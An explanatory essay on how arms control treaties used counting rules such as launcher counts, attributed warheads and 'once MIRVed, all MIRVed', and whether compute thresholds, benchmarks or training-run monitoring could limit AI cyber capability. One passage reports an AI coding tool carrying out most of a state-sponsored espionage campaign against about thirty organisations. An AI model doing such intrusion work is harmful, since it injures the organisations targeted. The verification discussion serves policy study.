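# Counting rules and proxy metrics in arms control, and whether they could limit AI cyber capability

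## What a counting rule is and why treaties needed them

A counting rule is the provision in an arms control treaty that determines which objects count towards a limit and how much each one counts. The number assigned to a weapon can differ greatly from its real load. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, counted every heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons as one warhead, although the negotiators knew that some American bombers could carry up to 20 nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, according to *The New START Treaty* (2022), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Inspectors would have found no weapons on the bombers to count, but the two sides still needed a number, so they agreed to count each bomber as one warhead.

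That number is a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for one the parties cannot observe or agree on. It is a poor measure of the bomber's potency, the military effect one item can produce regardless of how the treaty counts it.

### The weapons in question

Strategic nuclear warheads travel to their targets on delivery vehicles, which are missiles or bombers. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from an underground silo or a large truck, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a tube in a submarine's hull. The silo, truck or tube is called the launcher. A heavy bomber drops bombs or releases air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), which are small pilotless aircraft that fly the rest of the way to the target.

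A ballistic missile can carry several warheads. Each sits in its own reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped casing that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. If the missile can send each reentry vehicle to a different target, the vehicles are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Throw-weight is the total weight of warheads, dispensing mechanism and decoys that a missile can deliver. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones.

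MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, made warheads hard to count. When every missile had one warhead, counting the missiles was enough. The American Minuteman III can carry either one warhead or three, and outside observers can't see which because the nose cone covers them.

### Why negotiators counted launchers

A limit is worth little to a government that cannot check whether its rival keeps to it. In the 1970s governments had to check from outside, using their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. A satellite could photograph a field of silos, or submarines under construction in a shipyard. Satellites could not see inside a missile, and still cannot. Pifer (2010) wrote in *New START* that only on-site inspection would show Americans how many warheads a Russian missile held. The launcher was the part of the weapon that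 both sides could see, so the treaties counted launchers.

Even the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which did provide for inspectors, worked this way. Its ceiling was on warheads, but the parties never added up the warheads themselves. They counted launchers, assumed that each held a working missile, and gave every missile of a type the same number of warheads from an agreed database, a step known as attribution. The total then came from a sum over all types:

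counted warheads = (launchers of type 1 × warheads attributed to type 1) + (launchers of type 2 × warheads attributed to type 2) + …

The treaty attributed eight warheads to each D-5 missile, so a Trident submarine with D-5s in all 24 tubes counted as carrying 192 warheads, however many the navy had loaded. The counted total could differ greatly from the number of warheads deployed. In the last data exchange, in July 2009, the United States counted as having more than 5,900 warheads, but by Pifer's figures it deployed about 2,200.

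START I counted launchers, and an empty silo looks much like a full one from orbit, so an empty silo counted as full until its owner destroyed it, either by digging it out to a depth of at least eight metres or by blowing it up to a depth of at least six. The United States removed its Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 and Minuteman IIIs from another 50 by 2008, but had to keep counting the silos because it left them in the ground. Truck-mounted missiles are designed to be hard to find, so negotiators chose a point where they were visible. START I let American inspectors watch the gate of the factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and monitor the missiles as they left.

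The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no counting rule. It required each side to reduce its arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but let each decide which warheads counted. The United States included the bombs and cruise missiles stored near its bombers. Russia excluded its bomber weapons because none of them was on an aircraft. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the two governments used different measures to report against the same limit. Even a crude rule that counts each bomber as one weapon, when both sides may know it carries more, gives them an agreed way to calculate the total.

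### The agreements in order

In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox (2026) counts New START as the eighth agreement between Washington and Moscow on strategic nuclear forces since 1972. The table leaves out some of the eight and adds the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which covered non-nuclear weapons. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

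| Agreement | Signed | What it counted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | 1972 | Launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs | Ran out in 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles with MIRVs | Never entered into force |
| CFE Treaty | 1990 | Battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | Russia left in 2023; NATO states suspended it |
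| START I | 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 attributed warheads; 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, on each side's own definition | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads (the real number on missiles, one for each bomber); 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Expired in February 2026 |

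Over four decades, arms control treaties went from counting launchers to counting the warheads each type of missile might carry, and then the warheads each missile did carry. Each step required more access to the other side's bases. New START could count the actual warheads on missiles only because inspectors could pick a missile at random and check its warhead count against the declared number.

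NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated the CFE Treaty to make a large surprise attack in Europe impossible. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances in five categories of "treaty-limited equipment" between the Atlantic and the Urals. An old tank and a new one each counted as one toward the ceiling. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, though some estimates are nearer 50,000.

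### Where the treaties stand in late 2026

No treaty has limited the strategic forces of the United States and Russia since New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for another year after it expired. President Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

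For a couple of weeks, accounts differed on whether the limits had survived informally. On the day of expiry, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) described an understanding, reached on the sidelines of talks in Abu Dhabi, to observe the terms for at least six months. The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom confirmed the negotiations but not an agreement. Fortune (2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as replying the next day that an informal extension was hard to imagine. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said he knew of no such agreement. The talks clearly took place, but both governments disowned the result, so it seems safest to treat the understanding as discussed but not concluded.

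Russia did offer a conditional promise. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. This promise keeps the treaty's numerical limits but not its inspections, which could show what a missile carried.

Diplomacy since then has produced no successor. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said in October that the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'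 from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In December the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that negotiations had still not begun in any format.

The CFE Treaty still exists on paper, but almost no country applies it. Russia stopped carrying it out in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. On the same day, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. Suspension is a weaker step than withdrawal, and several governments wrote in their notices that they chose it so that they could return. Others have since suspended the treaty too, most recently Kazakhstan in December 2025, according to the log of changes in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*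 (the Netherlands keeps the treaty's official records). The database's list of parties has no suspension notice from Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine, though Ukraine in practice stopped applying the treaty when Russia invaded in 2022.

New START and the CFE Treaty broke down over what they covered and the politics around them, not over their counting rules. Yeaw complained that New START covered only American and Russian strategic weapons, leaving out China's strategic weapons and all three countries' shorter-range weapons. Russia blamed its exit from the CFE Treaty on NATO's enlargement, the alliance's failure to ratify an updated version, and transfers of conventional arms. These disputes don't show whether the proxies worked while the treaties were in force.

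### Why cyber capability has no yield

The same measurement problem now arises for artificial intelligence. AI cyber capability is an AI system's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alone or with human help. Around the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. If two governments ever wanted to limit AI cyber capability as one such guardrail, they would have to specify what the limit applied to.

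The obvious physical measure of a nuclear weapon is its yield, the energy it releases, although the strategic treaties did not use it. Yield is expressed in kilotons, and one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A 100-kiloton bomb releases the same energy over a city as over an empty desert. The damage does depend on the target, since a concrete silo survives a blast that flattens a house, but engineers can use the yield to work out the damage. The distance at which the blast still reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with eight times the yield reaches about twice as far. More important for a negotiator, changing the target does not reverse the ranking of two bombs. Delivered in the same way, a 100-kiloton bomb is at least as destructive as a 10-kiloton one against any target.

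Nothing in a computer attack plays this part. An intruder needs a vulnerability, a flaw in a particular piece of software, and an exploit, the code or series of steps that takes advantage of it. Suppose an AI system discovers a flaw in a popular mail server and writes an exploit. On Monday the exploit opens the mail of every organisation that runs the affected version and has no other defence against it. On Wednesday the maker issues a patch, a correction to the software. By the following week the exploit works only on organisations that have not installed the patch. The exploit has lost most of its potency, although the AI system has not changed. Whether the system finds another flaw also depends on how well other people have written and defended their software.

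There is also no single way to rank AI systems by cyber capability. Suppose one system is very good at breaking into websites but poor at attacking the controllers that run power stations, and a second is the reverse. Which is more powerful depends on the list of targets. A capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, has to fix such a list, and its score describes the system's performance against those targets on the day of the test. Two rival governments would have good reason to argue about the list, because they run different software, fear for different networks, and would rather not tell each other which of their own are weak.

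The lack of a yield does not by itself rule out a treaty on AI cyber capability. SALT and START did not cap yield either. The closest they came to limiting potency was START I's cap on throw-weight, and otherwise they counted launchers. Launchers worked as a proxy because they were physically tied to the missiles and warheads that mattered. No missile could be fired without one, and the parties could agree on a number of warheads for each type of missile. A treaty on AI cyber capability would need some other observable thing, tied to what an AI system can do in an attack about as closely as a silo is tied to its missile.

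## Four views on whether a crude proxy is good enough

People who study arms control have long disagreed about how closely a proxy must follow potency. Some think a crude count is good enough if both sides can see the objects, agree on the count and work out the worst case consistent with it. Others think that counting weapons led governments to negotiate about the wrong thing. The debate on AI has added two more views. One is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to count and cap. The other is that governments could monitor a sign of danger without claiming to measure the danger itself.

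### A crude count that bounds the danger

In arguing for New START in 2010, Pifer asked whether the treaty served American security, whether it left the United States a reliable deterrent, and whether inspectors and satellites would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for a response. A treaty can pass all three tests without measuring military power accurately. Pifer could therefore call the rule that counts each bomber as one warhead "somewhat arbitrary" and still urge the Senate to ratify the treaty.

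The argument depends on what counts as "militarily significant". Ten hidden warheads make little difference to a country that already faces 1,550, so the United States could tolerate an error of that size. A large breach would matter, but the United States planned to store many of the warheads it took off its missiles and could respond by putting them back. Pifer estimated that within months it could deploy perhaps more than 3,000. This reserve also shows that the ceiling was a weak constraint, because it limited only the warheads on missiles at any one time and left the United States the means to double them.

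New START also counted every warhead on a long-range missile as nuclear, even a conventional one. The count would overstate a country's nuclear force if it deployed conventional warheads, but inspectors did not have to tell the two kinds apart. Telling them apart would have required far more intrusive inspections. Pifer thought this was a good trade because the United States had no firm plans to put conventional warheads on these missiles and would need only a few if it later decided to.

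Defenders of the treaty reasoned the same way as it ended. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) responds to the complaint that the treaty covered too little. It says the treaty was not designed to limit shorter-range nuclear weapons or Russia's newer "exotic" systems, and that the next treaty should limit them. On this view, a partial limit is worth keeping while governments negotiate a fuller one.

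The reasoning fits into two lines of algebra. Suppose a country has several types of weapon. Let n be the number of items of a type and q the potency of each. Then

total potency = (n₁ × q₁) + (n₂ × q₂) + …

Now suppose a treaty caps the number of items of all types together at N, and no item of any type has a potency above some maximum, q-max. Putting q-max in place of every q can only make the sum larger, so

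total potency ≤ N × q-max

A government that can count the items, and has good reason to trust the maximum potency per item, knows the worst it could face without knowing the potency of any particular one.

Suppose there is no such maximum, and a treaty allows a country 1,000 launchers, each holding a missile with one warhead. Engineers then build a missile that carries 10 warheads and fits the same launcher. Once the country has refitted its whole force, it has 10,000 warheads on the same 1,000 launchers. If potency is measured in warheads, it has increased tenfold without the country breaking any rule.

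If the treaty also forbids missiles with more than 10 warheads, the bound holds again, at 10,000, but it is loose. A country that refits only 200 of its launchers has 2,800 warheads, yet a rival that cannot see inside the missiles must still allow for 10,000. Negotiators can tighten the bound with separate ceilings. If they permit 800 launchers for single-warhead missiles and 200 for missiles with up to 10, and satellites can tell the launchers apart, the worst case falls to 2,800. START I treated the heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, similarly, allowing 154 of them and 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles, or 10 each.

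The inequality has two further conditions. The parties must count every kind of item that matters, because a weapon outside the list adds potency without adding to N. The potencies must also add up in a common unit. Warheads come close enough to meeting this second condition for most purposes, though one warhead can be far more powerful than another.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre suggest that the same reasoning might work for AI in some cases. A "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one because the difference is in the software, so they propose limiting features that outsiders can see and the owner cannot easily change, such as size, weight, range or payload. If governments fear swarms of small armed drones that choose their own targets, they could ban all small armed drones, including those a human steers. Cold War treaties similarly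 banned whole classes of missile, whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. The drawback is that such a rule also bans weapons nobody objects to.

AI systems that break into computers have no physical features to measure, so Lamberth and Scharre turn to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. They argue that chip controls could work even if some chips were smuggled, because a smuggler would need a great many to make a difference. But they caution that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile. A trained model also needs much less compute to run than it took to train, so a stolen or published copy would be mostly outside the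 controls. In the inequality, N would be the amount of compute, which chip controls can limit, and q would be the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute, which they don't limit.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined the narrower problem of how one state could check that another was following a rule on AI. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreements: nonproliferation agreements, agreements between Washington and Moscow, and agreements on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker predecessors did worse, as when international inspectors focused on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections.

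Baker expects the foreseeable difficulties with AI to shrink to about the size of those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided two conditions are met. Researchers would first have to develop affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the owner's data and software. Governments would also need to set up a modest verification system early, with powers they could quickly extend.

One of Baker's sample rules would require developers to stop training a large model if its offensive cyber capabilities reached a certain level on an objective benchmark, meaning a standard test with a score. Baker offers the rule as an illustration and takes no position on whether it would be wise. The chip inspections the study describes might establish that a developer ran the test and stopped when required, but they could not establish that the score reflects what the model would do to a real network.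 That was a smaller worry in nuclear arms control, where everyone agreed on what a warhead was.

### Numbers that misdirect policy

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of arms control, criticized negotiators for "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers" in his essay "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985/86). Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes the essay at length in a blog post, Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Schelling wrote that hardly anyone gave a convincing reason for preferring fewer weapons to more, apart from saving money. People assumed that less was better, as they might if the goal were zero, but few serious participants believed that it was.

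Schelling wanted treaties to favour weapons that could survive a surprise attack but not carry one out. If both sides have such weapons, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its force. A launcher count leaves out most of the qualities that matter for this. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) quotes Schelling's list of what the talks had neglected: the number of warheads per target, readiness, speed of delivery, accuracy, and whether a commander can recall the weapon after launch.

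Schelling had seen the difficulty with numbers much earlier. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, argues that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for a low limit on missiles. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each missile carries one warhead, that each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and that a country needs 50 missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate.

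| Missiles the defender owns | Warheads aimed at each | Warheads the attacker needs | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 50 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 50 |

If each side is limited to 100 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them can reduce the defender to the minimum. If each side is limited to 400, the attacker would need 1,200 warheads to do this and has only 400, so the higher ceiling is safer. Schelling and Morton Halperin were similarly open-minded about numbers in their 1961 primer, *Strategy and Arms Control*. According to Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, they thought that some kinds of weapon should be cut and that others might even increase.

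If every missile carries 10 warheads and the ceiling stays at 400 missiles, the attacker has 4,000 warheads. It can deliver the necessary 1,200 with 120 missiles and keep 280 in reserve. The defender's surviving missiles also carry 10 warheads each, so it might need only five of them to retaliate, instead of 50. But the attacker could leave it with only about three by aiming seven warheads at each silo, which would take 2,800 of its 4,000. Although the two sides have equal numbers of missiles and warheads, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I for President Nixon, described the same problem in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983. He argued that a rough balance in delivery vehicles had made surprise attack less likely, but that multiple warheads would give the advantage back to the attacker even if the totals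 stayed equal.

This objection is more fundamental than the complaint that N × q-max is a loose bound. Even if every q were known exactly, the total would not show whether the situation was dangerous, because the danger depends on how one side's weapons match up against the other's. A supporter of crude counts can answer that a treaty could count something better, as START I began to do with its extra ceilings on heavy missiles. But a supporter who says this accepts Schelling's main point, that negotiators must decide what they fear before they choose what to count.

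Krepon accepts most of the critique but thinks numbers help show whether a rivalry is stable or growing more dangerous, a use that Schelling overlooked. He adds that reductions help keep other countries committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world has given up nuclear weapons. Cameron, a historian, argues that Schelling judged the treaties by a goal that was only part of their purpose. American and Soviet leaders also used them to contain quarrels over Germany, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and steady their own alliances. The United States kept improving its weapons partly to convince allies such as West Germany that it would still defend them, which gave those allies less reason to build their own bombs. If Cameron is right, the political bargain partly depended on the technical race that Schelling deplored. But his argument makes it hard to show that a treaty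 failed, since a treaty with several purposes will usually have served at least one of them.

China's growing arsenal has given critics of numerical limits a new argument. *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, March 2026), cites the US Defense Department's estimate that China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 now and could have 1,000 by 2030. Equal ceilings made sense for two roughly equal powers, but they work less well for three. If the United States, Russia and China may each have 1,000 warheads, the United States faces a combined 2,000 held by two governments that it regards as each other's partners. If the American ceiling rises to 2,000, Russia and China together only match the United States, and they have fewer warheads than the United States, Britain and France combined.

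A deal is arithmetically possible. If Britain and France have 500 warheads between them, ceilings of 1,500 for the United States and 1,000 each for Russia and China would leave the three Western allies level with Russia and China combined, at 2,000. But Russia and China would each have to accept a lower limit than the United States. Nelson and O'Hanlon doubt that binding caps would last without a political alignment and a degree of verification that do not exist today.

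They would rather have governments exchange data and declare their plans, with monitoring to check whether behaviour roughly fits the declarations. They warn that a precise ceiling nobody can verify creates "false precision" and may encourage each side to prepare for the worst. Their proposal still includes a kind of soft numerical ceiling, in the form of political benchmarks that discourage large increases above today's levels.

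Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, proposes a treaty that would bind the United States and Russia to exchange data, notify each other of changes and admit inspectors. It would either have no central limits or set them safely above New START's, so that Washington could respond to China. The aim is to prevent each side from arming expensively against a threat it has imagined. The two countries would nevertheless count more than before. They would declare their total arsenals, including warheads in storage, and inspectors would visit the storage sites.

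Pifer agrees with much of this, and also listed transparency and predictability among New START's main benefits. In CISAC's *What comes after New START?* (February 2026), Pifer called bringing in China and limiting all Russian warheads a laudable goal. The two views differ on whether the ceiling does anything that information alone does not. In New START, the ceiling helped settle how much each side had to reveal. Pifer says the Russian military resisted sharing data from missile flight tests because no limit in the treaty required it. Without a limit, two suspicious governments would have no such standard for deciding which disclosures were necessary, and would have to bargain over each one.

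### AI as the wrong kind of thing to count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreed limits on AI. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI. A missile is always a weapon, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case.

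The paper describes two cases that illustrate this point for cyber capability. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest had existed for 27 years. Five months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. A treaty that counted cyber weapons would not have counted Claude Code, because programmers also use it for ordinary work. Including such tools would extend the treaty to much of the software industry.

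Dodge and Hochberg think the real competition is over inputs: chips, the factories that make them, skilled people and electricity. They cite estimates that the United States and its allies, which control several of these, will keep that control for five to ten more years. They recommend using strict export controls to deny those inputs to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, without asking for anyone's agreement.

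Part of their case is that China would sign a treaty, ignore it and benefit while American courts hold American firms to its terms. If so, even a treaty on missile silos, which are easy to count, would fail, and the lack of a unit for AI would hardly matter. But that lack would still be a problem for two entirely honest governments, because they would not know what to limit. The two claims therefore need separate answers, and only the one about units concerns proxies.

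Dodge and Hochberg seem to contradict Baker on the historical record. They describe Soviet and Russian compliance as extremely poor, while Baker writes that both countries are widely considered to have mostly complied with their bilateral nuclear treaties. Krepon, recalling a list of Soviet violations drawn up by hawks in the Reagan administration, thought some of the charges were true and most were exaggerated. Separating detection from enforcement resolves some of the disagreement. Baker claims that the strongest systems detected violations. Dodge and Hochberg's leading example is Germany after the First World War, where a better proxy would not have helped because the other powers knew about the breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and did not punish them.

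The export controls they propose instead also need a proxy. They write that GPU-hours, a measure of how long AI chips have been running, are not suited to inspections or ceilings, yet export controls depend on someone noticing where the chips go. They admit that this works badly at present. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. An export control must also specify which chips it covers, and any line between chips is a guess about what people could do with them. The advantage of acting alone is that a government can draw that line itself and move it whenever it likes.

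Lamberth and Scharre are closer to this position than their title suggests. They also regard chips as the part of AI that governments can control, and they cite the American export controls of October 2022 as a working example. Unlike those who hold this position, they think rivals might someday agree on such limits.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose in a closing note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their paper that contains the category-error claim, and that the section's ideas came from one author's conversation with the model. This is a reason to be careful about treating the passage as the settled judgement of two specialists, though it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

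### A warning indicator instead of a measure

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, accepts that compute does not measure what a model can do, but asks how it might still be useful. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), he imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A run above the threshold would be legal as long as the developer declared it and let monitors follow it. The agreement would not limit how capable the resulting model could be, because it governs, in Daley's words, "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

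The bargain would give each government time to prepare for the other's large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and months of coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model exists. A rival that learns of it early may avoid having to mobilise later in an emergency, at great cost. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, and if both would lose more from such emergencies than they would gain by hiding their own runs. Daley also says that a government that believed its lead would be decisive would have no reason to join.

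A proxy used as a warning indicator, rather than as a measure of capability, does not need the bound N × q-max, which fails if q can grow without limit. It works if dangerous advances usually come with large training runs and large runs are hard to hide. It can still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute or raise an alarm over a harmless one trained with a lot. Governments can tolerate some of these errors, as they do with other intelligence, provided they do not treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

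Daley considers it a political question how many errors governments should tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections had some value, but no sensor reading could show that seven was enough or that three was too few. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

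Daley draws on the work of Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, since the limits of instruments and the difficulty of cheating are known. Politicians choose within that range, and some of them exploit the remaining doubt. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban treated this possibility as decisive, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard to apply. Pifer's test for New START involves the same kind of judgement, because somebody has to decide which violations are militarily significant and how soon they must be detected.

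Daley expects this to be harder for AI, because each improvement in monitoring can make another part of the problem worse:

1. To show that it is complying, a state must provide data on its chips and training runs, and those data also reveal how fast it could mobilise and where its bottlenecks are.
2. Fearing this, the state restricts what it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying.
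3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more access, and the fear of espionage grows.

Daley argues that better analysis does not resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking records, including those a rival stored years before. Baker is more hopeful and believes that privacy-preserving inspection could reduce worries about secrecy to a level that states have accepted before. Daley would welcome such methods but asks for a stricter standard he calls "filterability", under which the inspected state could check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that it is conjecture whether anyone can build a system that does this against a determined government.

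Daley advises starting tests before negotiating positions become fixed. Engineers from several countries would try out monitoring systems, measure what they detect and what information they leak, and use methods agreed in advance to examine claims about evasion. Scientists spent two decades doing similar work on the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but Daley doubts that AI allows that much time. He also insists that the monitoring must work while training is under way, because a government that discovers a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model has had no warning.

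Daley agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that nobody can count AI capability, but disagrees that this leaves nothing to monitor, because a large data centre is a physical installation that uses a visible amount of power. Albertson's nuclear proposal also gives up the cap but keeps the flow of information. Albertson's inspectors would count the weapons themselves, whereas Daley's monitors would watch an activity that often, though not always, comes before a dangerous capability.

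### Six questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a government should accept or how far it should trust a rival. The rest is about six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Can a rule put a ceiling on potency that nobody can see? N × q-max is worthless without one, and missiles with several warheads put the idea to its hardest test.
2. Can a treaty deliberately count less than the real load and still be worth having? Pifer thought so in the case of bombers, while Nelson and O'Hanlon's warning about false precision points the other way.
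3. Does a cap on numbers shift rivalry into quality? Schelling's complaint about neglected technology suggests that it might, and the history of tanks, aircraft and warships offers evidence.
4. Can rivals agree on how to read an indirect measurement? Daley's account of adequate verification implies that instruments alone will not bring them to agreement. Disputes over the yield of nuclear tests show how two governments handled the problem.
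5. Does AI cyber capability have any unit that two governments could count? Dodge and Hochberg say no, Baker's sample rule assumes a benchmark that could serve as one, and Daley's proposal tries to do without.
6. Can an agreed proxy keep its meaning while AI improves? Baker, Daley, and Lamberth and Scharre all accept that a fixed compute threshold would lose touch with capability over time, which leaves open whether a treaty could revise it fast enough.

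## Missiles with several warheads: can a rule bound what nobody can see?

SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. It held ICBM launchers to the number each country had or was building, which was 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if they retired an older launcher for each tube they added.

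The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested any. The US Air Force put Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. According to *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, the navy's 320 Poseidon missiles carried another 2,880 to 3,200 warheads by 1982. The Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs. In December 1979 it had 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 submarine tubes, 2,348 in all, almost exactly the number it had or was building in 1972. Yet by 1982 each side had about 7,500 warheads on its ballistic missiles, or roughly three for every Soviet launcher. Neither country had to break SALT I to get there, because the agreement capped the number of launchers (N) but not the number of warheads on each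 one (q-max).

### Once MIRVed, all MIRVed

SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), set a q-max using flight tests, the one occasion when a missile's load is visible, because radar can follow the reentry vehicles as they separate. The treaty counted an ICBM or SLBM as MIRVed if its type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner had also flown it with one. Lowenthal gives the rule its usual name, "once MIRVed, all MIRVed".

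*Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, from November 1975, contains an American proposal to count any missile as MIRVed if its booster had flown even once with MIRVs. The Soviet Union stood to lose by this rule because it had tested three of its ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, with both single warheads and MIRVs. A footnote records that the Soviet delegation rejected the proposal on instructions from Moscow. The Soviet wording would have counted only launchers that actually contained missiles with MIRVs. That definition was more accurate, but without inspectors neither side could have applied it to the other's silos. By 1979 Moscow had accepted the cruder American definition.

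Satellites could photograph silos but not the missiles inside them, so the treaty needed a matching rule for launchers. If a launcher had ever contained or launched a missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, apart from those used for tests and training. If the Soviet Union had put single-warhead missiles in half its SS-19 silos, that half would still have counted as MIRV launchers.

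This still left a problem where different types of silo looked alike. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had SS-19s with MIRVs near older SS-11s without them, in silos that were hard to tell apart from orbit. The treaty settled the dispute by counting every ICBM launcher in the two areas as a MIRV launcher, so even the SS-11 launchers counted against the Soviet limit on MIRV launchers. To prevent further disputes, the treaty required that any launcher built or substantially rebuilt in future show from the outside whether it was for missiles with MIRVs.

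The ceilings sat one inside another:

| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | All ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles launched from aircraft |
| 1,320 | Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, aircraft-launched ballistic missiles with MIRVs, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
| 820 | Launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs |

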